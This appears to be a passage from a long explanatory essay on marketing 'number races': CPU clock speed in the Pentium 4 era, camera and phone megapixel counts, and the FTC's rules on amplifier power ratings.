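The first term is the number of instructions the task needs. An advertisement that gives only gigahertz omits both that number and the instructions per clock.

Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, argued on stage in New York on 18 July 2001 that clock speed alone was a poor measure of performance. A Mac with an 867 MHz PowerPC G4 finished a task in 45 seconds, while a PC with Intel's 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 took 82 seconds to do the same task. Multiplying each time by the clock speed gives about 39 billion cycles for the G4 and 139 billion for the Pentium 4. The Pentium 4 ran almost twice as many cycles per second but needed about 3.6 times as many to finish.

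The cycle counts don't show why, because the two chips had different instruction sets. The same program became a different list of instructions on each chip, and each total depends on both the length of that list and the number of instructions completed per clock.

Apple also chose the task. Low End Mac's notes on the speech describe a Photoshop project, evidently the same test, on which the G4 was 84% faster, and a video job that the G4 finished in less than half the Pentium's time. At a similar contest in January 2001, a 733 MHz G4 ran a script of 140 editing steps on a film poster in 24 seconds and a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 took 36, according to the University of Utah's *Keynote Address*. The Pentium 4 needed only 3.1 times as many cycles in that contest.

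The two chips had nearly the same peak arithmetic speed. The G4 could do eight floating-point operations per cycle and the Pentium 4 could do four (Glaskowsky 2000, *Pentium 4 (Partially) Previewed*). That makes 6.9 billion operations per second for the 867 MHz G4 and 6.8 billion for the 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. The gap on stage therefore came from other factors, such as the memory, the pipeline or how well Adobe had tuned Photoshop for each chip.

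### How a longer pipeline raises the clock

A processor fetches each instruction, identifies the operation, gathers the data, performs the operation and stores the result. In a pipeline, several instructions are at different stages at once, like cars on an assembly line, and each moves forward one stage per clock tick. A tick can't be shorter than the time the slowest stage takes, so engineers who want a faster clock divide the work into more, shorter stages.

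Each stage also adds a fixed overhead, because a small circuit called a latch has to hold the result until the next tick, and the timing needs some margin. *Increasing Processor Performance by Implementing Deeper Pipelines*, a 2002 paper by the Intel engineers Sprangle and Carmean, calculates the effect for a Pentium 4 at 2 GHz. One cycle lasts 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Overhead takes about 90 of those and leaves 410 for work, so a 20-stage pipeline does 8,200 picoseconds of work. Dividing that work among 50 stages gives 164 picoseconds each, and adding the 90 back makes a cycle of 254 picoseconds, or 3.9 GHz. Two and a half times as many stages therefore give a little less than twice the clock speed. However many stages the engineers added, the clock could never pass 11.1 GHz, because at that speed the overhead would fill the whole cycle.

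A longer pipeline also wastes more cycles when the processor has to refill it. Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the processor hasn't yet computed. Rather than wait, the processor predicts the outcome and starts on the instructions that should follow. If the prediction is wrong, it discards that work and refills the pipeline, which wastes about 20 cycles with 20 stages and about 52 with 52 stages. Data from memory also takes more cycles to arrive when cycles are shorter, since the memory is no faster.

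Sprangle and Carmean estimated how much these delays would reduce performance if Intel doubled the Pentium 4's clock speed by lengthening its pipeline. They simulated 91 programs, including office software, game-style multimedia and scientific code. The caches in their table are small stores of data on the chip.

| Source of delay | Cycles at 2 GHz | Cycles at twice the clock speed | Share of instructions per clock that remains |
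|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 98% |
| First-level cache | 2 | 4.5 | 95% |
| Second-level cache | 12 | 32 | 90% |
| Mispredicted branch | 20 | 52 | 87% |
| All four together | | | 72% |

A chip that runs at twice the clock speed of another but completes 72% as many instructions per clock is about 1.44 times as fast. A buyer comparing gigahertz would have expected it to be twice as fast.

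Raising clock speed with a longer pipeline also produces more heat. A chip's switching power rises in proportion to its clock speed, and a longer pipeline adds latches that also consume power. *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance*, a 2002 IBM study by Srinivasan, Brooks and colleagues, estimated that shortening the stages of a floating-point unit by about half would nearly triple the number of latches it needed. For the chip as a whole, switching power grew faster than the square of the pipeline's depth.

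### From 10 stages to 31

Intel's Pentium III used the P6 design, which had a 10-stage pipeline and was close to its clock speed limit by 2000. Intel had trouble making a 1.13 GHz Pentium III (AnandTech, *Hyper Pipelined Technology*), and its smaller rival AMD had already beaten Intel to 1 GHz.

The successor, the Pentium 4, had 20 stages, in a new design that Intel called NetBurst. Microprocessor Report (2000), a trade newsletter, describes an early demonstration in which the chip ran at 1.5 GHz, but the only program on it was a meter that displayed its clock speed. Intel ran other demonstrations, including an executive's PowerPoint slides, at a lower speed that it did not specify.

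Glaskowsky, writing for the same newsletter that August, noted that Intel had announced a speed of at least 1.4 GHz but no performance figures. He expected the chip to execute fewer instructions per clock than the Pentium III, especially in office programs, which have many branches, but to do well in multimedia, where branches are rarer and easier to predict. He also pointed out that the pipeline had grown by more than the stage count suggested. Intel had moved instruction decoding out of the main loop, so 16 stages now did what five had done before. Two of the 20 stages only carried signals across the chip.

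The new chip had 42 million transistors, against 26 million in the Pentium III, and reportedly about twice the area. At 1.4 GHz it drew 66.3 watts. One heat sink Intel showed weighed about a pound, and Intel proposed adding four mounting holes to the standard motherboard so that the computer's case could carry the weight. This was a lot of heat for the time, but AMD's 1 GHz Athlon, released in the first half of 2000, drew 65 watts, according to Abort Retry Fail's *Intel and the New Millennium*.

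Intel released the Pentium 4 that November, and its clock speed rose as the designers had intended, reaching 2 GHz in August 2001 and 3.06 GHz in November 2002. Bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* quotes an Intel spokesman as saying, when the chip was at 2 GHz, that the design could reach 10 GHz in its lifetime.

Performance rose less than clock speed, even when the design stayed the same. Sprangle and Carmean looked at published Pentium 4 scores on a test from SPEC, an industry body whose members agree on rules for measuring processors. Between 1.5 and 2 GHz, performance rose about 65% as much as clock speed, so a 33% higher clock speed made the chip about 22% faster on that test. Within one family of chips, the one with the higher clock speed was still faster.

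Prescott, the Pentium 4 version Intel released in 2004, lengthened the pipeline to 31 stages. The Register's *Prescott pipeline longer than Northwood's* had predicted that Prescott might run some programs more slowly than its predecessor, Northwood, just as the Pentium III had beaten early Pentium 4s in some applications. The design would be worthwhile only at around 4 GHz, a speed Intel expected to reach by the end of that year but never reached. By early 2005 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz. AnandTech calculated that this was only 25% above the speed of late 2002, whereas Intel had doubled the clock speed in the two years before that. Intel rated the 3.8 GHz chip at about 115 watts.

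### Whether marketing distorted the design

Steve Pawlowski, a senior Intel engineer, conceded in The Register's *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!* (2011) that the Pentium 4's long pipeline may have been a marketing decision, but added, "that's what people bought at the time." Intel wanted to tell the market that it had the fastest part in gigahertz. Apart from marketing, he said, P6 had improved so much on the design before it that Intel's engineers expected to repeat the feat and grew more aggressive.

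Pawlowski said power did not worry them much at first, since the parts then drew perhaps 40 to 60 watts. Intel's own figure for the first Pentium 4 was slightly higher, at 66 watts.

Museums Victoria, an Australian museum body, writes that by 2000 the belief in clock speed was influencing chip design, and that Intel gave up performance per cycle to raise clock speed. Before the Pentium 4 went on sale, Glaskowsky wrote that if programs didn't speed up along with the clock, some people would say Intel had designed the chip to look better than it was. He noted that Intel could have added a faster cache, a faster connection to memory and the new multimedia unit to the Pentium III, which would have improved its performance, possibly at lower cost, without raising its clock speed. In the multitask model, these changes are work on the quality that the headline number doesn't measure.

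Bob Colwell was chief architect of Intel's main processor line from 1992 to 2000, according to ACM SIGMICRO's *Oral Histories*, and wrote *The Pentium Chronicles* about that work. In a lecture abstract, he described the Pentium 4, like the two generations before it, as very much the product of simulation and measurement. He added that architects also make many choices by feel and intuition, which leaves room for the market's preferences to influence the design.

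Explaining Intel's mistakes, Colwell says in *Multi-Core?* (Needle, 2005) that the company had no real competition from 1995 to 2000, "and that's when you get stupid and lazy." Intel designed the Pentium 4 during those years. The two-firm example, in which each firm raises its number for fear of the other, therefore explains the hurry to sell 2 GHz chips in 2001 better than it explains the decision to build a 20-stage pipeline.

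The best defense of that decision is Sprangle and Carmean's paper, which argued that Intel should go much further than 20 stages. In their model, performance kept rising until the pipeline for a mispredicted branch was about 52 stages long and the clock speed had roughly doubled. The gain was 35% to 90% over a chip like the Pentium 4, depending on the size of the cache and on how well designers could reduce the delay from wrong predictions. They checked the model against a simulator, which they had checked against published scores. Both worked on Intel's processors, so they had reason to favor the strategy, but they argued that it would improve real performance as well as clock speed.

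They said little about power in their paper. They acknowledged in one sentence that deeper pipelines would use more, and added that the alternative, a wider chip that handles more instructions at once, would too.

Srinivasan and colleagues included power in the calculation. They simulated an IBM-style processor on 21 SPEC programs and a database workload, and estimated its power use from the circuits of an existing chip. They measured the length of a pipeline stage in FO4, a unit of delay that stays comparable across manufacturing generations. One FO4 is the time a simple switching circuit takes to drive four copies of itself. Shorter stages mean a deeper pipeline and a faster clock.

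The best stage length for speed alone on the SPEC programs was 10 FO4. Sprangle and Carmean's 52-stage optimum works out to 9.9 FO4 per stage, so the two companies' results for speed nearly matched. Srinivasan and colleagues included power by dividing the cube of the speed by the watts. A chip that is 10% faster can therefore use up to 33% more power without scoring lower. They used the cube because lowering a chip's voltage cuts its power by roughly three times the percentage that it cuts its speed. The best stage length on this score was 18 FO4, and the design that was best for speed alone scored only half as well.

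In the speed results, every design from 8 to 15 FO4 came within 5% of the best performance. The clock at 8 FO4 runs almost twice as fast as at 15, so a company could nearly double its advertised gigahertz while making the computer at most 5% faster or slower. Srinivasan and colleagues called the urge to go for the highest frequency "a known weakness even among savvy end users and therefore processor design teams."

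The database workload favored still longer stages, of 25 to 28 FO4. Further IBM simulations in 2003, on 55 workloads, found a similar gap, with the best stage at 8.9 FO4 for speed alone and about 20 FO4 with power included. Including power cut the best depth between decoding and execution from 22 stages to eight. The result depended heavily on how much weight the score gave to power. When the score was speed divided by watts, instead of speed cubed divided by watts, the best design had no pipeline at all. The two IBM studies show that the right depth depends on what a watt costs the buyer, which no advertisement for a desktop computer gave in 2002. Neither study therefore proves that Intel chose wrongly.

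Sprangle and Carmean's paper puts one FO4 at about 25 picoseconds in the manufacturing process of the early Pentium 4, so a 500-picosecond cycle at 2 GHz is about 20 FO4, close to the optimum IBM found when it included power. Spreading the same work over Prescott's 31 stages gives about 14 FO4. IBM's score at 13 FO4 was 27% below its peak under one set of assumptions. The comparison is rough, since IBM modeled a different processor and Prescott did more than split the old work into smaller pieces. Still, it suggests that the 20-stage chip was a defensible design that also happened to sell well, and that the distortion came later, when Intel lengthened the pipeline again to keep clock speed rising.

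Performance reviews also support a mild view of the early chips. In *Intel's Pentium 4 2.4GHz*, Shimpi (2002) thought the chip had improved a lot since the version he scorned in November 2000, and he subtitled his review "Taking the Lead."

### Attempts to change the number

Clock speed sold computers because ordinary buyers had no other figure to compare. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Beats AMD To 2 GHz* called it the most important selling argument and said poorly informed buyers assumed a higher clock speed meant higher performance. InternetNews' *Intel Revs its Engines with 2GHz Chip* treated Intel's 2 GHz launch as partly a reply to AMD, which had reached 1 GHz first. Companies with slower chips had to explain the lower clock speed or promote a different number.

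Apple called the belief that clock speed measures performance the "megahertz myth," and its head of hardware, Jon Rubinstein, gave a tutorial on pipelines after the July 2001 demonstration. His explanation was sound, and the G4's seven pipeline stages against the Pentium 4's 20 did account for some of the difference. But Apple kept advertising clock speed. On the day of the demonstration, it issued a press release in which Jobs called the new machines the fastest Macs ever and gave their megahertz in the same sentence (Apple, 2001). The headline of its January 2002 release announced a "Dual 1-GHz Power Mac G4" (Apple, 2002).

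That release also compared Apple's dual-processor machine with a PC that had one 2 GHz Pentium 4. Apple claimed a lead of up to 72% in Photoshop and over 300% in encoding DVD video. *New PowerMacs* (2002), a post on the blog USS Clueless, complained that Apple hadn't said which test it ran or how it had set up the PC. The blogger was nearly certain that Apple had used Photoshop 6.0, which ran badly on PC processors, instead of later versions that fixed the fault. He offered no proof, but nobody could check his claim without Apple's details.

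By September Apple's footnotes had improved, and Apple (2002) named the programs it had used to compare two 1.25 GHz G4s with a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4. It reported that the G4s led by up to 43% in encoding video, up to 90% in editing images and up to 440% in scientific analysis. This tenfold spread between tasks is a good reason not to judge a computer by any one number, including its time on a Photoshop script. Apple's campaign taught people to distrust gigahertz but gave them no other measure for comparing two computers in a shop. In 2005 Apple announced that it would switch to Intel's processors, and Jobs gave performance per watt as a reason.

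AMD instead offered buyers a substitute for clock speed. From late 2001 it sold the Athlon XP under model numbers that looked like clock speeds. The Athlon XP 2100+ ran at 1.73 GHz, but shoppers would naturally assume it matched a 2.1 GHz Pentium 4. Shimpi found that the chip kept up quite well with the fastest Pentium 4 of the time, although its clock ran almost 25% slower. The model number was therefore a better guide to performance than the clock speed.

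AMD assigned its model numbers itself, and each one still used a single figure to represent performance on every kind of program. The numbers also kept buyers thinking in megahertz, since they meant something only beside a rival's clock speed. Shimpi noticed that many users were no longer impressed by Intel's clock speed increases, and thought the reason might be either AMD's model numbers or a better-informed market. An effect on sales is harder to find. AMD had roughly 20% of the market in August 2001, according to InternetNews, and in December 2005 Colwell still spoke of 25% as a share it might reach in a few years.

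Benchmark scores were another possible replacement, and buyers sued Intel over them. In *Skold v. Intel*, a California class action, they alleged that Intel had secretly shaped benchmarks to favor the first Pentium 4 chips and had let reviewers believe the tests were independent. Intel denied wrongdoing but agreed in a 2014 settlement to pay $15 to each eligible buyer of an early Pentium 4 computer and to give $4 million to education. No court ruled on whether Intel had rigged the scores. The payments came more than a decade after the sales.

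### How the race ended

Intel stopped raising clock speed when its customers would no longer accept the heat. Pawlowski recalls that companies buying server processors said they would not go beyond 130 watts per socket (the fitting that holds one processor), and that the limit for desktop computers was certainly lower. He described this as Intel's wake-up call. Companies running thousands of servers paid to power and cool them, so they had much more reason to care about power use than someone with one computer at home.

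Competition from AMD was another reason. AMD's Opteron, a server chip from 2003, ran at a lower clock speed and used less power, but still performed well. Part of its advantage came from circuits on the chip that connected it directly to memory. Sprangle and Carmean had estimated that a chip like the Pentium 4 spent about 28% of its time waiting for memory, and a faster clock does not shorten that wait. When asked why "little AMD" had got there first, Pawlowski said that AMD had nothing to lose. Meanwhile, buyers were moving to laptops, which had neither the space nor the battery for a Pentium 4.

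In October 2004 Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4. Its chief executive, Craig Barrett, said in *Intels Barrett* (Gibson, 2004) that the whole world had been "blasting along in the gigahertz war" and that the heat had become too great to keep running more transistors faster. In a change known inside the company as "the right-hand turn," Intel would put several processors, or cores, on each chip and build on the Pentium M, a laptop chip descended from the old P6 design. Barrett said the Pentium M was far more power-efficient than the Prescott Pentium 4.

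Computerwoche's column *Ahead of the Curve* credited ordinary customers with Intel's move away from clock speed, praising them for seeing through NetBurst. The other evidence suggests they played a smaller part. Intel's server customers set a limit on power use, though they may still have wanted higher clock speeds within it. Colwell said that the move to several cores owed far more to the difficulty of cooling fast chips than to user demand, and that much software couldn't yet use the extra cores. If he wanted a faster computer, he said, he would start by adding memory. Better information and AMD's ratings probably made the change easier to sell, but Intel stopped competing on clock speed after its engineers could no longer raise it within the power limits that large customers would accept.

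Pawlowski remembers 2005 as the low point, when Intel was still pushing megahertz and trailing its competitor. In 2006, the Core 2 desktop chip matched the performance of the chips it replaced at as little as half their clock speed. Intel would have found such a chip very hard to advertise in 2001.

In 2004 Intel began to advertise its processors by model number, so that a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 became the Pentium 4 550. These numbers ranked Intel's chips against each other but, unlike AMD's ratings, gave no hint of how a chip compared with a rival's. The two companies therefore had much less basis for a race over headline numbers, and shoppers had no figure for comparing chips across brands unless they looked up a benchmark.

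Clock speeds recovered slowly after the drop. IBM's mainframe chips passed 5 GHz in 2010. In 2013 AMD sold a desktop chip that could reach 5 GHz, but it had the same heat and power problems as earlier high-clock chips. By 2018 many of Intel's ordinary processors could run above 4 GHz.

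## The record of camera megapixels

Camera makers kept advertising higher megapixel counts for years after Intel stopped competing on gigahertz. A camera's megapixel count is the picture's width multiplied by its height, in millions of pixels. Detail depends on the number of pixels along each side, so it grows only with the square root of the total. Doubling the detail takes four times as many pixels, and going from 8 to 10 megapixels, a 25% increase, adds only about 12% in each direction.

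Going from 8 to 10 megapixels raises the comfortable print size from 12 by 16 inches to 13 by 19, according to Neocamera's *Still Running The Megapixel Race... Now At 10 Megapixels* (2006). Sellers also had some choice in how they counted megapixels. Panasonic's LX2, one of the first 10-megapixel compacts, recorded 10 megapixels only in wide-screen pictures, and fewer than 8 in the usual 4:3 shape. majid.info's *The megapixel myth* (2004) complained that a camera whose sensor had 6 million light-sensing spots could be sold as a 12-megapixel camera.

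### More pixels on the same sensor

A compact camera has a small sensor, the chip that records the image. Shutterbug's *High-Resolution Digicams* gives 8.8 by 6.6 millimeters for a large compact sensor, compared with 23.6 by 15.8 for a typical digital SLR, a bulkier camera with interchangeable lenses. If a maker adds pixels without enlarging the sensor, each pixel has to be smaller.

A smaller pixel collects less light. Light arrives as photons, at random, so the number a pixel collects typically varies by the square root of that number. A count of 6,000 photons varies by about 77, or 1.3%, and a count of 1,000 varies by about 32, or 3.2%. This variation appears in a photograph as speckle, which photographers call noise.

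The lens sets another limit. Light spreads as it passes through an opening (diffraction), so even a perfect lens blurs a point into a small spot. Quality Magazine's *The Shrinking Pixel* gives the spot's radius as 1.22 × wavelength × f-number, where the f-number is the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.555 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), the spot is about 3.8 micrometers across at f/2.8. The table applies these rules to the 8.8 by 6.6 millimeter sensor.

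| Megapixels | Width of one pixel (micrometers) | Light per pixel, against 2 megapixels | Most detail per direction, against 2 megapixels | Width of blurred spot, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 100% | 1.0× | 0.7 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 33% | 1.7× | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 25% | 2.0× | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 17% | 2.4× | 1.7 |

Even a perfect lens blurs a point of light into a small spot, and real lenses blur it more. The spot from a perfect lens fits inside one pixel on a 2-megapixel sensor but covers nearly two on a 12-megapixel sensor of the same size, so some of the added pixels record only blur.

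### The race in compact cameras

The average point-and-shoot camera that Americans bought from the six leading brands had 2.8 megapixels in January 2003 and 5.6 in May 2006, according to Lou, Prentice and Yin's *The Effects of Product Ageing on Demand* (2008). This doubling raised the possible detail along each dimension of the image by about 41%.

Camera makers responded to each other's launches within weeks. Business Today's *End of the pixel war* describes one company launching a 3.2-megapixel camera, another launching a 4.1-megapixel one, and someone soon reaching 5. Eleven leading makers announced 132 new models in 2004.

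Image Engineering, a German laboratory that tested cameras for magazines, dated the arrival of 6 megapixels to the Photokina trade fair of 2004 and of 8 megapixels to 2005, in a text that DragonLogos posted in *Six Mega Pixels should be enough for most*. In early 2006 Canon replaced 7-megapixel models with the 6-megapixel SD700 and A700. Neocamera's *Quitting The Megapixel Race* (2006) took this as the first sign of defeat.

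Neocamera expected makers to compete next on ISO, the setting for a camera's sensitivity to light. Most consumer cameras had stopped at ISO 400 when Fuji released models with usable pictures up to 1600. Olympus and Panasonic quickly offered 1600 too, but their pictures at high settings were very poor, so within about a year the ISO number had begun to mislead buyers.

Canon's retreat didn't stop other manufacturers. By August 2006, Casio, HP and Panasonic had announced four 10-megapixel compacts between them. By 2009, Gizmodo considered 10 to 12 megapixels normal for a pocket camera, and Sony Ericsson had put a 12-megapixel camera in a phone, matching the pixel count of Nikon's $3,000 D700.

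In March 2009 Akira Watanabe, who managed SLR planning at Olympus, told CNET that 12 megapixels was enough for most uses and that the company's E-System cameras would stay out of the "megapixel wars." CNET's report, reprinted in Unique Photo's *Olympus declares 12 megapixels is enough* (2009), said Olympus had declared an end to the race. But Watanabe was talking about SLRs, not compacts, and in July he told LensTip, "I have not said we will stop the pixel race," though he thought the count mattered less now that cameras had passed 10 megapixels (Olech, *Interview with Akira Watanabe Manager*, 2009).

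Canon also went back down, from 14.7 megapixels in the G10 to 10 in the G11, as a photographer pointed out in the DPReview forum thread *RX100*. By August 2010, compact cameras had leveled off at 10 to 14 megapixels.

### Whether small pixels made worse pictures

Image Engineering believed the megapixel race had been spoiling pictures since 2004. Its staff had noticed that the compact cameras they tested were getting worse, with noise in dim light and colored fringes along high-contrast edges. In a text reposted in Muzich's *best digital pics with 6 megapixel* (2008), they wrote that the best compromise was 6 megapixels or, better, pixels wider than 3 micrometers. The two rules are equivalent for the sensor in the table.

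The usual reply is that nobody looks at single pixels. If a maker splits one large pixel into four small ones, each gets a quarter of the light, which halves its signal-to-noise ratio. But printing both pictures at the same size averages the four small pixels. The four collected as much light as the large one, so the print should be no noisier.

Measurements on big cameras support this. The camera tester DxO Labs compared two Canon SLRs on a print of 30 by 20 centimeters, and Mighty Imaging's *More resolution = less noise* (2009) reproduces the result. The model with more pixels had a signal-to-noise ratio about 3 decibels higher, or about 40% on the scale usual for cameras. PetaPixel's *Why Lower Resolution Sensors Are Not Actually Better in Low Light* (2021) describes a similar test of two Sony cameras, the 12-megapixel A7S III and the 61-megapixel A7R IV. Prints of 11 by 17 inches hardly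 differed in noise, and at 22 by 33 inches the 12-megapixel camera was noisier. The A7R IV looked worse only on a screen at full magnification.

Neither test settles the argument about compacts. The A7R IV's sensor is about 36 by 24 millimeters, so even with 61 million pixels, each pixel is about 3.8 micrometers wide, above Image Engineering's threshold.

Much smaller pixels also produce noisier images in dim light, because the electronics add a small error each time they read a pixel. Suppose the error is three photons, and in dim light a large pixel collects 100 photons while four small ones collect 25 each. The total noise is √(100 + 9), or 10.4, for the large pixel and √(100 + 4 × 9), or 11.7, for the four small ones, so the small pixels do about 10% worse. With 100 times as much light, the gap is about 0.1%. Lensrentals' *Sensor Size Matters* (2012) likewise finds that pixels as small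 as a compact camera's lose dynamic range, the span between the darkest and brightest tones they can record, mainly at high ISO. Newman, in *Bob Newman says that early critics of high pixel counts*, argues that the early critics were misguided, but he concedes a slight penalty in extreme low light, along with larger files and slower shooting.

Averaging also removes less noise when neighboring pixels share an error. In the DPReview thread *downsampling to reduce noise*, the site's editor, Phil Askey, posted a test on a picture whose noise came in grains two pixels wide. A reader replied that he could clearly see the noise fall in Askey's images.

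Sensors also improved during the race. Canon's EOS-10D had twice as many pixels as the EOS-D30 from two generations earlier, on a sensor of the same size, yet was less noisy, according to majid.info. Image Sensors World's *3um Pixel* (2008) likewise argued against Image Engineering that a sweet spot for old sensors might not hold for new ones. Image Engineering was probably right about dim light and the compacts of 2005, but its 6-megapixel limit was already becoming outdated when it launched its campaign.

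Camera makers also improved features other than megapixels. In the figures from Lou and colleagues, the average compact of May 2006 was less than half the volume of the average 2003 model and had a longer zoom and a larger screen. The mean price had fallen from about $360 to $250. Buyers could see all of these improvements in a shop, but the complaints were about how cameras performed in dim rooms, which was harder to check there.

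### What sales data can separate

In the camera-choice experiment, researchers could change the megapixel count without changing the photographs. In the market, cameras with more megapixels were also newer, and buyers may have chosen them for that reason.

Haynes, Thompson and Wright (2014), in *New Model Introductions, Cannibalization and Market Stealing*, followed 336 cameras on the price-comparison site NexTag from December 2003 to March 2005, using clicks through to sellers as a proxy for sales. They sorted the cameras into four formats, such as compacts and SLRs, and ranked them by megapixels as a rough measure of quality. New models took market share from older ones in the same format, and the main estimates suggest that a firm's older models lost even more share to its own new models than to a rival's. A camera maker that released no new models would therefore lose sales, as in the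 two-firm example.

The study is less clear about how much of this was due to pixels. In a simpler check on their results, Haynes and colleagues found that each newer camera in the same format was associated with a 0.33% fall in an older model's sales. For newer cameras with at least as many megapixels as the older model, the fall was 0.45%. The difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. They also can't estimate the effect of a model's own megapixel count, because they studied how each model's share changed from month to month, and its pixel count never changes.

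Lou and colleagues analyzed sales of 351 point-and-shoot camera models from 2003 to 2006. In their simplest estimate, an extra megapixel was associated with about 56% more sales among cameras with the same price and other features. The figure dropped to 13% when they accounted for months since the model's launch. In a version that corrects for makers setting prices based on things about demand that researchers can't see, accounting for time since launch reduced the effect of a megapixel from 74% to 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. In their most detailed model, which lets buyers' tastes differ, the value of a megapixel roughly halved but stayed clearly positive.

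Much of the apparent demand for pixels was therefore demand for new cameras. But controlling for age may understate the effect of megapixels, since a 4-megapixel model looked old partly because its rivals had 6. The true effect of megapixel count probably lies between the estimates with and without age.

### Why the race faded

The megapixel race slowed because each increase gained less. No regulator stepped in, the makers reached no agreement, and they faced no limit like the one Intel's server customers imposed on power. A compact with 14 megapixels offered at most 18% more detail per direction than one with 10, while Business Today estimated that about 5 were plenty for small prints and pictures on social networks. Professionals had reached this point earlier. When Phase One announced 39-megapixel equipment for studio photographers in 2005, *Pros Appetite for Megapixels Is Sated* (Ronald,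 2005) found them skeptical, largely because the price stayed around $30,000.

Megapixel counts also stopped distinguishing good cameras from bad ones. In India in 2010, 10-megapixel cameras started at 4,000 rupees, while the top compacts, at 10,000 rupees or more, had 14 megapixels. In the two-firm example, a firm no longer benefits from raising the number once few buyers choose by it, and by then camera makers could promote high-definition video instead.

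### The return in phones

Phone buyers also came to compare cameras by megapixels. Scientific American's *Camera Megapixels* reports that some CNET readers were disappointed when Samsung announced the Galaxy S III in 2012 with 8 megapixels, because rumors had led them to expect 12. By February 2016, phones had gone from 8 to 12 to 16 megapixels and beyond, and *Smartphone Makers Are Finally Moving Past Megapixels* (Eadicicco, 2016) reported that the industry was losing interest in megapixels.

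Phone makers raised their camera counts to 48, 108 and 200 megapixels. Pixel binning made this possible. The sensor groups neighboring pixels under one color filter and combines their readings, so groups of four turn 48 megapixels into 12, groups of nine turn 108 into 12, and groups of 16 turn 200 into 12.5. Apple stayed at 12 while its competitors went higher, then moved to 48 with the iPhone 14 series, as Amateur Photographer noted.

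Binning let phone makers raise the megapixel count with much less harm to low-light pictures. In dim light the phone combines pixels, and in bright light it can use the full count to enlarge part of the scene. *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Samsung, proposes varying the size of the pixel groups across a single picture.

Phones in 2026 have 200-megapixel telephoto cameras with pixels about 0.5 micrometers wide. The sensor is therefore about 50 square millimeters, slightly smaller than the compact sensor in the table. Combined in groups of 16, its pixels act like 2-micrometer ones, so the picture is much like that of a 12-megapixel compact from 2009, though with newer electronics and software. At f/2.1, the aperture of the Oppo Find X9 Pro's telephoto camera, even a perfect lens blurs a point of light into a spot nearly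 six pixels wide.

Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era*, simulated how much detail smaller pixels add. They shrank the pixels from 0.75 to 0.35 micrometers and widened the lens opening so that each pixel still got the same light. This fit 4.6 times as many pixels into the same area, enough for 114% more detail in each direction. With conventional processing, detail increased by only 50% to 56%, measured by the finest pattern that kept half its contrast.

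They then processed the same images with a neural network trained on that particular lens and sensor. As the pixels shrank, the detail it resolved improved by 25% in one direction and 56% in the other, but from a starting point about three times as high as with conventional processing. With the largest pixels, the network resolved nearly twice as much detail as conventional processing did with the smallest. Li and colleagues work for Glass Imaging, which sells this kind of software. Their conventional processing was also quite basic, so a good phone probably does better. Even so, the choice of software made more difference than the number of pixels. The company still presents its network as a reason to build sensors beyond 200 megapixels.

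## Horsepower, amplifier watts and vacuum-cleaner watts before and after rules

Governments and trade associations intervened in the races over amplifier watts, horsepower and vacuum-cleaner watts by setting how sellers had to measure the number, persuading makers to hold it down, or capping it by law. The megapixel race faded without any rule.

### Amplifier watts

In 1972 a seller could advertise the same stereo amplifier at 10 watts or 100. Popular Electronics' *The Hi-Fi Power Rating Hassle* (1972) gives the example of an amplifier that delivers 10 watts continuously to each of its two channels. Adding the channels together gives 20 watts, and quoting "music" power, which counts short bursts, gives 30. "Peak" music power gives 60, a loudspeaker with lower impedance (roughly, electrical resistance) gives 80, and running only one channel gives 100.

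Makers of cheap equipment freely used the generous figures. Wachner and Robbins, who ran an amplifier company, write in *FTC Power Ratings* (1975) that "$199 complete" systems advertised at 350 watts made conservative manufacturers cringe. Ten times the power sounds only about twice as loud, but a buyer who expected 100 watts and got 10 would notice.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published its Amplifier Rule on 3 May 1974. The rule required any seller who advertised an amplifier's power to state its continuous power per channel, measured with both channels of a stereo running. The amplifier first had to run for an hour at one-third of its rated power and then for five minutes at full power. The room had to be at least 77°F, so that sellers could not pass the test by cooling the equipment.

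One-third power is close to the worst case for heat. In an idealized amplifier of the usual design, the output transistors give off the most heat at 4/π², or about 41%, of full power. At one-third power they give off 99% of that maximum, which is about 40 watts per channel in an amplifier rated at 100. The audio reviewer Julian Hirsch (1977), in *A Good Word for Bureaucracy*, recalls that amplifiers that had been reliable in people's homes overheated or blew up in the test. Many makers had to improve their cooling, and a few lowered their ratings slightly.

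Two years later, every amplifier that Hirsch's laboratory had tested under the rule met its advertised rating. He thought makers would once have advertised the same equipment with 10% to 20% more power. Stereo Review's *Audio News* (1976) noted that advertisements for $150 systems with "100 watts of 'peak effective power'" had been gone for at least a year.

Manufacturers kept competing on watts after the rule. Receivers with more than 100 watts per channel were rare when the FTC made the rule and fairly common by 1977, when several offered 160 to 180. Prices per watt had mostly held steady despite inflation. Hirsch doubted that ordinary competition would have achieved as much in two years, but he acknowledged that falling costs elsewhere may have paid for the extra cooling. The evidence that the rule made power ratings accurate is therefore better than the evidence that it made amplifiers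 more powerful. The extra power was real, but going from 100 to 160 watts adds only about 2 decibels, a small difference to the ear.

### How the loopholes grew

The 1974 rule let sellers choose the load impedance, frequency range and distortion level for their tests, as long as they disclosed them. All three affect the result. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024), which explains why the agency amended the rule, gives two examples. One amplifier delivers 215 watts into 8 ohms, 350 into 4 ohms and 550 into 2 ohms, and another might deliver 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 at 5%.

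In 2000 the FTC stopped requiring these disclosures in media advertising, but still required them in brochures and specification sheets. It also cut the power for the warm-up hour from one-third to one-eighth of rated power, which reduces the heat in the idealized amplifier by about a fifth.

Home-theater receivers have five or more channels that usually share one power supply, so a receiver can give one channel far more power than it can give all of them at once. The rule required makers to test all "associated" channels together, but nobody had settled which channels those were. In 2002 the FTC put off a decision so that the industry could agree on a method. The trade association wrote a standard, but few companies adopted it, and in 2010 the FTC issued guidance that makers must test at least the front left and front right channels together.

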